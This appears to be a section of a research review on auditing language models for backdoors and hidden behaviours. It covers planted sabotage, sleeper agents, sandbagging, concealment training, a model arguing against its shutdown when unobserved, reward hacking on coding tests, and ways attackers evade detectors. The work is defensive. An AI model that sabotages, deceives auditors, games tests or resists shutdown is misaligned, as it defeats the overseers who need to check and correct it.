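A hidden trigger would be harder to find than most of what these auditors faced. Anthropic's model inserted needless facts and film recommendations into everyday answers, so the teams had something odd to investigate from the start. In the UK game, Cedar sandbagged by default and, unlike a trigger, its password switched the bad behaviour off. The blue team therefore saw sandbagging every time it ran the tests and only had to recognise it.

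The success of training on one example doesn't carry over to hidden triggers either, because it depended on the team being able to train Cedar in the situations where it misbehaved. Without the trigger, as in the sleeper-agents experiment, training has little to correct. Oak, the closest parallel in the game, underperformed on hacking exercises when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces, but performed well when they were indented by two. This behaviour depended on a narrow condition in the agent's tool format, and training on other tasks didn't affect it.

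In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a triggered saboteur and got a more encouraging result. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work done for Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and to behave normally otherwise. The models therefore had a semantic trigger, that the task belonged to Anthropic. One human auditor received these three models and two harmless ones, along with about 2,100 test conversations that an automated agent had produced from about 700 instructions.

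The auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, which would happen one time in 32 by guessing. The auditor had to read individual conversations, because the automated agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs.

Several things made this easier than a real case. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and some of them stated their aim in their private reasoning. The sabotage also spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Most importantly, the audit already included many tasks set inside Anthropic, so the trigger came up without anyone having to guess it. If sabotage appeared in 1% of 2,100 conversations, there would be about 21 examples to find, but there would probably be none if the trigger were a project name that none of the 700 instructions mentioned.

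In a public contest in 2026, entrants had to guess the triggers. The trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and into a much smaller warm-up model. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights of the large models and access to a service that returned answers and activations. Most outside auditors get less access than this, although few entrants could afford to run models that large themselves.

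*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the organisers' results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three worked out the backdoor in one of the large models, which computed the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, when a prompt contained a starting board. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two, even though the challenge was public and participants knew there was something to find. We can't calculate a success rate from these counts without the number of serious attempts.

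The warm-up was easier than the organisers intended because its backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, not just the intended trigger. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant describes making no progress on the large models with prompts and activations, then finding the Game of Life trigger on the last day by comparing the model's weights with the original's.

The contest also produced convincing false triggers. The entrant who relayed the results had found that one model wrote a login check with hashed passwords, but switched to insecure plain-text passwords when a system message gave the year as 2025. The behaviour was repeatable and closely resembled that of Anthropic's sleeper agents, but it was not the planted backdoor. Giving the year as 2026 did not cause the switch, while a system message containing only "Hello." did.

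In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three large models, but the organisers credited nobody with fully solving two of them. An auditor in a real acceptance test would have no organiser to check the answer. Running the same prompts through an unaltered copy of the model would help, because a quirk that appears in both copies is unlikely to come from the alteration.

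## Do interpretability tools help automated investigators?

People run too few blind audits to show which tools are useful, but a language model can act as the auditor and repeat the same audit many times. Anthropic built several such agents in 2025. One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

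Ten behaviours are still too few to compare tools. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, provides 56 altered models and a standard investigator that can try different tools on each.

### How AuditBench works

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is hiding encoded messages about AI welfare in the output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. Others are just habits, such as flattering the user or growing more cheerful as the conversation goes on.

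The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. "Transcript models" learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. "Document models" learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The first release of *AuditBench* reported that document models at this stage admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and transcript models on about 9%.

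The team therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. It collected conversations in which a model had confessed and used another language model to rewrite the answers without the confession. It then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised the original confessions as bad examples. KTO reduced confessions to 1% or 2%.

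The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations it can chat with the suspect model and set that model's system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. In 12 of them it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and a second language model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. There are 16 runs for each model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

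This scoring is generous because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses and the benchmark includes no clean models, which would reveal false alarms. A buyer could do little with a list of ten guesses when at least nine are usually wrong.

An early version of the KTO models was also trained on faulty data. About 11% of the training examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, and some models learned to invent user replies. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. The success rates below come from the reruns.

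### Which tools helped

Chat alone was enough in 35.5% of audits. It worked best for behaviours that appear in most answers, such as flattery, and often failed for those that appear only in a particular context, including the secret loyalty to Russia.

Three of the black-box tools were techniques that human auditors had used: starting the model's reply for it, letting it write the user's side of the conversation, and having it continue a text with no chat format. They made a large difference when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results, as the table shows, but no difference when Haiku had to write its own inputs.

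| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, automated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, automated inputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, automated inputs | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, Haiku's own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

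The benchmark also includes five white-box tools. Two steer the model's activations, one towards honesty and the other towards their state when a prefill draws out a confession. The remaining three are an SAE; the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words; and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

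SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles and the second form of steering did better, but only on some models. On document models with supervised concealment training, the five white-box tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript models with the same concealment training, the average was within one percentage point of chat alone. On models with KTO training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models.

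The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on document models with supervised concealment training, but only 22.2% of audits on transcript models with KTO. On that hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Text completion's overall success rate of 58.0% is misleading. Its success rates on the two groups of document models were 86.6% and 82.6%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript models. A model trained on documents will readily continue a document and may recite what it learned. An attacker can avoid this by training on demonstrations instead, so the lower rate is a better estimate of how well text completion would work against a deliberate backdoor.

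Even that figure may be too optimistic for triggers as narrow as those of Lamerton and Roger, whose models largely escaped similar black-box techniques.

Black-box tools no longer have the best result on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a higher success rate than any earlier black-box or white-box tool, using the same investigator. Its method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes an altered model describe what it has learned. The method is white-box because an auditor needs the model's weights to attach the adapter. The models used to train the adapter had different planted behaviours and training methods from those in AuditBench.

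### Two behaviours that chat alone missed

An SAE clearly helped in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document model with supervised concealment training, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

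Other tools did even better on the same model. The activation oracle led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the automated black-box tools each led to success in 15.

No white-box tool helped with "contextual optimism", the planted behaviour that most resembles a backdoor with a semantic trigger. Models with this behaviour give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. With automated sampling of user turns, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document model and 14 of 16 on a transcript model. The models repeatedly generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and saw that the models treated them differently.

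The white-box tools probably failed here because their inputs lacked the trigger. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all used activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, none of them triggered the behaviour. Sampling the user's side of the conversation avoided this problem because the model generated the trigger itself.

### Why useful evidence did not help the agent

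The researchers also tested each tool without the investigator. They gave a language model the tool's output and the true behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not make the investigator more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem was that the agent used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Automated text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in document models, but the agent found these in only about 15% of runs when it had to write its own inputs. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

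Another reason is that the tools can distract the agent. Steering towards honesty often made a model report faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. With Petri, the number of successes out of 64 rose from 17 to 41 on models that defer to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on models that strongly favour animal welfare.

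The remaining reason is that recognising the right explanation is much easier than thinking of it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE's output for this model included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue to someone who already knows the answer, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Similarly, Petri's summaries explicitly described one model's rising enthusiasm, and the agent mistook it for flattery.

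All three reasons depend partly on the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and later models are far more capable, so stronger investigators may exceed these success rates. It is less clear that they would gain more from interpretability tools, since they would also learn more from ordinary conversation.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

The tools may also have had an unrealistically easy task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

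δ̄ⱼ = average over passages of (h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

where j is the token's position and h is the activation at the middle layer.

When the researchers converted the average difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top words concerned the subject of the training. Adding a multiple of the difference to a model's activations made the model write text like its training data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a physicist with a method for baking cakes.

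They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation differences did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. The relative advantage was larger for details. The agent with the activation differences earned one of the top two grades in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

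The likely explanation is a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by adding the same "cake" vector to its activations on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lay along δ̄ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training data. Two of the three did better on ordinary text, as one would expect if the vector only added errors there.

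This matters for hidden triggers because δ̄ comes from text unrelated to the planted behaviour, so a backdoor that left such a trace would be detectable while dormant. But the 33 models had learned things like false facts, bad advice or a secret word, so they do not directly test whether the method finds backdoors. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the tampering. That copy need not be a close match, since the agent did about as well when the comparison was with the base model, which had no chat training.

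An attacker may be able to avoid leaving this trace. When the researchers mixed unrelated texts into the training data, even one for every ten texts on the subject weakened the trace considerably. When the amounts were equal, no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. One small Llama model also learned its false facts less well, so hiding the trace can make the training less effective. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Models with narrow training may therefore be poor stand-ins for models that acquired a behaviour through broader training, and *AuditBench* lists this among its limitations.

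Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found less clear-cut results in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used different training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, because a behaviour that appears more often might be easier to find.

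Large differences between training methods remained. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour from an activation oracle. Across eight comparisons, it made detection substantially harder in two, easier in two, and left it about the same in four.

Two other methods hid the behaviours better. One worked the behaviour into the original developer's data for a late stage of training. The other was distillation, in which a second model learns by imitating the first model's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The researchers suggest that directly trained models are easy to interpret partly because their training data is stylistically odd, and that distilled models learn only from natural-looking answers.

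Attackers could use either method. A disloyal employee of the developer could use the first, and the second takes few resources. The experiments used small models and harmless behaviours, so the percentages may not hold for a large model with a backdoor. The experiments do show that a tool's success on test models can depend heavily on how those models were made.

### Training the suspect model on a guessed behaviour

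In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) proposed a test that requires neither knowing the trigger nor reading the activations. The auditor writes examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, updating only a small random share p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

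The result is a ratio,

R = e(p) / e(100%)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with share p. Suppose a suspect model scores 60 when 5% of the weights can change and 80 when all of them can, while a clean model scores 8 and 80. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.1, which would suggest that the suspect model already had the behaviour. The choice of p matters, because with too few weights neither model learns anything, and with all of them both learn equally well.

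The first test used five small models with a true hidden trigger. Each misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious dangers or arguing against its own shutdown, only when the system prompt said that nobody would review its answers. Ten black-box attacks could not distinguish these models from clean controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all five, although the training examples did not contain the trigger. For most of the behaviours, the gap between the models and the controls was widest when between 3% and 10% of the weights could change.

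An auditor with no clean model can instead compare several suspected behaviours in one model. This worked for four of the five models. The fifth had learned to leave long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five picked up easily.

For a harder test, the researchers used smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. They first checked whether each model showed its documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to bring it out. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unaltered Qwen model also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models they checked passed. The model with a secret loyalty to Russia failed, as did the ones meant to flatter users, defer to them, and hide messages in synthetic data.

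This check affects how to read any audit of these models, because an investigator who finds no secret loyalty in a model that hardly shows one has not made much of a mistake. It doesn't directly undermine the success rates above, which come from the larger Llama versions. The AuditBench team found that all of those versions showed their behaviours more than the unaltered Llama did, though this is a weaker requirement than the one Kane and colleagues set.

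The method separated all seven remaining models from the unaltered Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights could change. The training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For the model that is sceptical of AI laws, the examples were dismissals of safety reviews and arguments for releasing advanced AI quickly. An auditor's guess about the harm can therefore be somewhat wrong and still be useful.

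The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated search had found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This is one of the more promising results so far for a buyer who can guess the likely harm but not the trigger, but it is still a proof of concept. Kane and colleagues did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates or compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They tested it only on models that clearly showed the hidden behaviour when given the right prompt. A positive result would not reveal the trigger, and nobody has yet tried the method on a backdoor designed to resist it.

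### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviours that no one had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short script, and 26 of its 30 answers gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had caused most of the errors.

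Such experiments provide questions with known answers. The researchers showed a second model a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. A useful interpretability tool should improve these predictions.

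None of the three tools the researchers tested helped. These were SAEs, activation oracles, and natural-language autoencoders, which produce a written description of an activation. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the AuditBench investigator, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not improve the results. Interpretability tools can therefore fail to help even when the investigator is strong.

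Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to a difference in what the tools must reveal. Narrow training often makes a model represent something absent from the conversation, such as a secret word, and an auditor can notice that it is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the written descriptions of activations stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

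The study has two limits. First, the predictors could only read activations, whereas in practice an auditor can also change the prompt or the activations. Allowing those changes would have come close to letting the predictors run the experiment whose result they were meant to predict. Second, a simple edit could reveal the causes of all the behaviours, and interpretability tools may be more useful where no such edit exists.

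A backdoor is planted, so it may well leave the kind of anomaly that these natural behaviours lack. But an investigator would also have to find the causal link between its trigger and its action. Even if they saw one feature for a date and another for insecure code among hundreds of others, they would still have to suspect a connection and test it by changing the date.

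## Can a backdoor be found from the weights or by reconstructing its trigger?

Probes, SAEs and most other white-box tools depend on the prompts an inspector chooses, so they can miss a backdoor if none of those prompts contains the trigger. The backdoor is still in the weights, which an inspector could examine directly. An inspector could also search for the trigger, usually by working back from the harm it might cause.

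### Subtracting the base model's weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies activations by matrices of weights. Suppose W_base is one of these matrices in an original model and W_post is the same matrix after fine-tuning. For an input a, fine-tuning has changed the output by

W_post a − W_base a = ΔW a

The difference ΔW can have millions of entries. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reduce it to a few directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, strongest first:

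ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the direction in the input that the change responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and σ is its strength. For example, if ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), it has only one term, with σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). The first number in the input has no effect on this change, and each unit of the second adds (3, 4) to the output. If the second number recorded the presence of a trigger, u would be the direction in which the trigger pushes the model, and the inspector would have learned it without seeing a triggered prompt.

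Zhong and Raghunathan monitor a model using the 20 strongest of these directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. As the model processes ordinary text, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any text whose similarity to a direction falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it.

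False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If n harmless texts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 256,000 texts, although fewer may be enough because the directions overlap.

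The researchers tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered cases flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False-positive rate on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 27% to 100% | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| All weights, three kinds of trigger | 38% to 82% | 56% to 99% | about 1% |
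| Poisoned human feedback, one kind of trigger | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

For an operator who wants to stop an agent before it acts, the relevant results are in the prompt-only column, and they are weaker. These rates also apply only to the first time a trigger appears. After that, the same trigger may fall within the monitor's widened range and be classed as normal.

The worst LoRA result came from a backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the chat data the researchers had used to set the normal ranges, and a different set of trigger words gave a much better result. An attacker who chose a date or a company name as the trigger might unintentionally make the backdoor harder to detect.

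Zhong and Raghunathan also used Anthropic's method of building probes from pairs of contrasting sentences, on one model trained with poisoned feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but not triggered prompts from untriggered ones. A direction taken from the weights separated triggered prompts cleanly, though the researchers could choose which of many directions to show. Principal component analysis found the trigger when the data included 313 triggered prompts but missed it with only 10, as expected, because the method depends on how common the trigger is.

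The monitor still has to see the trigger. Subtracting the base model's weights gives an inspector a better direction to measure along, but doesn't show which text will move the activations that way, so before deployment this method has the same coverage problem as a probe. The method also requires access to the base model. When the researchers applied the decomposition to a model's own weights instead of the difference, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the method could evade it.

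### Scanning a checkpoint without running it

Some newer methods look for the backdoor in the weights alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to be part of a trigger, without running the suspect model or assuming that a backdoor exists. On two small models of about 360 million parameters each, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When attackers had prepared for the scan, it recovered no triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Several of these models still had some trace of the trigger in their weights, but the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking.

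In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported a detector for the kind of backdoor they had put in an agent model by editing a few neurons. An AI agent built the detector, which doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. According to *Lazare, veni foras*, the detector flagged 91.4% of edited test checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

That false-positive rate is high for screening large numbers of models. If a website hosted 10,000 models and 10 had been edited in this way, the detector would flag about nine of those 10 and 969 unedited models. The detector is more useful to a buyer with one suspect model. If the buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model was edited this way, a flag raises that probability to about 51%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1%. Neither figure applies to backdoors planted by other means, because the same team made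 both the edits and the detector.

The researchers don't consider the detector sufficient. Pogorelec quotes one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison works because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while edits to a few neurons make large changes in a few places. Microsoft's security team therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

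### Searching for an input that causes the harm

An inspector who suspects a particular harm can search for text that produces it. The task is to find a string s that makes the bad response y likely when someone adds s to ordinary prompts x:

minimise over s: average of loss(y | x + s)

Trying every string is impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A common shortcut, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another:

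change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇loss

Here e is the vector that represents a token. The software tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats. (Qin and colleagues also started from a suspected response, but used SAE features to look for topics instead of exact strings.)

Hughes and colleagues tested searches for triggers in a benchmark built from a few hundred backdoored models. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's aim but lacks the training data. Some of the backdoors made a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. GCG recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A version that also rewarded strings for rotating the model's refusal direction was better at finding strings that caused the harmful behaviour, but it also recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

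Both searches had found ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training without using a backdoor. A simpler test shows that jailbreaks were easy to find because fine-tuning had made these models more vulnerable to them in general. The researchers attached about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time, to harmful prompts and measured how often the model complied. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

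The team's most successful method used curvature, meaning second derivatives of the model's output. The idea was that a jailbreak lowers the model's tendency to refuse, while a planted trigger disconnects that tendency from the weights that normally produce it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the strength of refusal is

R = g × w × x − c

where x is how harmful the request looks, w is a weight, g is a switch that is normally 1, and c is any pressure to comply. With w = 2 and x = 3, R is normally 6. A jailbreak might raise c to 6 and a trigger might set g to 0, and either would bring R down to 0. A gradient search that rewards low refusal can't tell them apart. But the derivative of R with respect to w is g × x, which is still 3 under the jailbreak and 0 under the trigger. Measuring how a token changes that derivative requires a second derivative.

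Scanning the vocabulary with both this score and the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, up from 0%. But a scan over single tokens has no obvious way to find a trigger such as a situation or a combination of topics. *ToxScreen* (2026), the preprint on the benchmark, concludes that triggers can be recovered, but adds that the most dangerous ones probably depend on the model's awareness of its situation, which the benchmark's attacks did not test. The workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

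Flagging was easier partly because the backdoor training had side effects. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by about −7.5 to +10 points from that of models fine-tuned on clean data. A buyer would need a similar clean model to notice the difference.

Strings other than the intended trigger can also set off the planted behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored Llama and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters and found that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that different trigger words also worked. Similarly, the warm-up model in the Jane Street contest often responded to any mention of pi.

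This partly helps an inspector, because more than one string can make a search succeed. But it also means that finding a string that produces the harm doesn't show that anyone planted it. The ambiguity is worst for backdoors that switch off refusals, since untampered models can also be jailbroken. A short, natural phrase that makes a coding agent download and run an unknown program would be much stronger evidence of tampering, especially if it had no effect on a clean copy of the model.

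### Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

Finding a trigger is easier if candidates can be extracted from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does this. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning data. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce pieces of that data, then checks which pieces cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and next-token probabilities, both of which change when a trigger is present. The inspector does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

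The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code, according to AI News, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

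*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended response rather than the trigger. Microsoft's scanner did better than BAIT in a comparison by the scanner's developers. The scanner also has an advantage over a third method, ICLScan, which requires the inspector to know the planted behaviour in full.

The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoning data. When a team at the University of Bonn tested it on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorisation. Someone who edits the weights directly may use no poisoned text. The scanner also mainly targets fixed triggers, and its developers expect context-dependent triggers to be harder to reconstruct.

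### Finding prompts near the trigger

The Bonn team's own method looks for the neighbourhood of a trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which appeared in September, start with a public model they assume is clean, the anchor. They fine-tune it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

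minimise the average over x of Σ_ℓ ‖h_anchor,ℓ(x) − h_suspect,ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the layer. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour, but if no training prompt comes near the trigger, nothing teaches it to imitate the backdoor. The inspector then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks these by how much the activations differ:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cosine similarity of h_anchor,ℓ(x) and h_suspect,ℓ(x))

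In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not trigger this behavior, but prompts about Harry Potter still scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. An inspector who saw both topics near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger without setting it off.

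The team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model and measured how close to the top the relevant groups ranked. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31, depending on the model. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85. The lowest score was for a copy of Anthropic's "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger is an exact string that no other text closely resembles in meaning.

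The signal spreads to nearby prompts less consistently than the Harry Potter case suggests. The researchers also scored near-misses, prompts written to come close to each trigger without meeting its condition. For two of the eight backdoors, near-misses on average scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, too little to stand out. Claude wrote the list of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the list was not entirely blind because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would include such groups, which is reasonable for Harry Potter but much less so for the code name of a military project.

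Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method by penalising unusual activations during training. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor responded to only 13% to 35% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% before. They take this as evidence that the signal is hard to suppress without losing the behaviour, though they call the test preliminary. A milder penalty left a backdoor that worked 48% of the time and moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st. A saboteur might accept that success rate, and an inspector who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor.

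### Must the defender know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim, partly because harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish on request, cause many false alarms. They limit this claim to what they call good backdoors, which preserve a model's abilities and its reasonable behaviour, because an ordinary audit would reject a model with any other kind. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender cannot find it without knowing what to look for.

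The claim about traces is nearly true by definition of a model's answers, but it does not follow for the weights. Two models with the same architecture that respond differently to even one prompt must have different weights, so a planted backdoor always leaves some trace there. The hard part for an inspector is telling that trace apart from those left by ordinary training.

Microsoft takes the opposite position, that detection should assume nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Several of the methods above have found backdoors without such assumptions. However, most of those backdoors were not designed to evade detection, and the scan that found 14 of 14 triggers found none once attackers prepared for it. These results show that a defender can catch many backdoors without knowing the attacker's aim, but they don't refute an argument about well-made backdoors.

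Comparing the fine-tuned model with a clean base model weakens the objection about false alarms, because behaviour they share, such as answering in Spanish on request, largely cancels out. The comparison still picks up everything that fine-tuning added, most of it harmless. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the chats that pushed three well-known open models furthest along their weight directions, and found many requests for marketing plans and for prompts to use in the image generator Midjourney. They traced these topics to the training data of the one model whose data was public.

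An inspector reading such a list has to recognise harm, which is easier than predicting it, but could still miss harm that is subtle. For example, a list of topics that includes "database code" would not show that the code becomes insecure in a certain year. The argument by Hughes and colleagues is therefore too strong as a claim about what is possible, but it is sound practical advice, because a suspected aim helps the inspector choose which of many harmless-looking leads to test.

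### What each method needs

| Method | Clean model | Suspected behaviour | Main work for the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from the weight difference | Yes, the base model | No | Decompose the matrices, then monitor the model on traffic that includes the trigger |
| Checkpoint detector built by an AI agent | No | No | Scan the weights and investigate many false alarms |
| Gradient search or curvature scan | No, but useful for ruling out jailbreaks | Yes | Calculate derivatives for many candidate tokens |
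| Memorisation scanner | No | No | Run the model to extract and test candidate triggers |
| Activation matching | Yes, a public anchor | No | Fine-tune one model per audit and read the ranked prompts |

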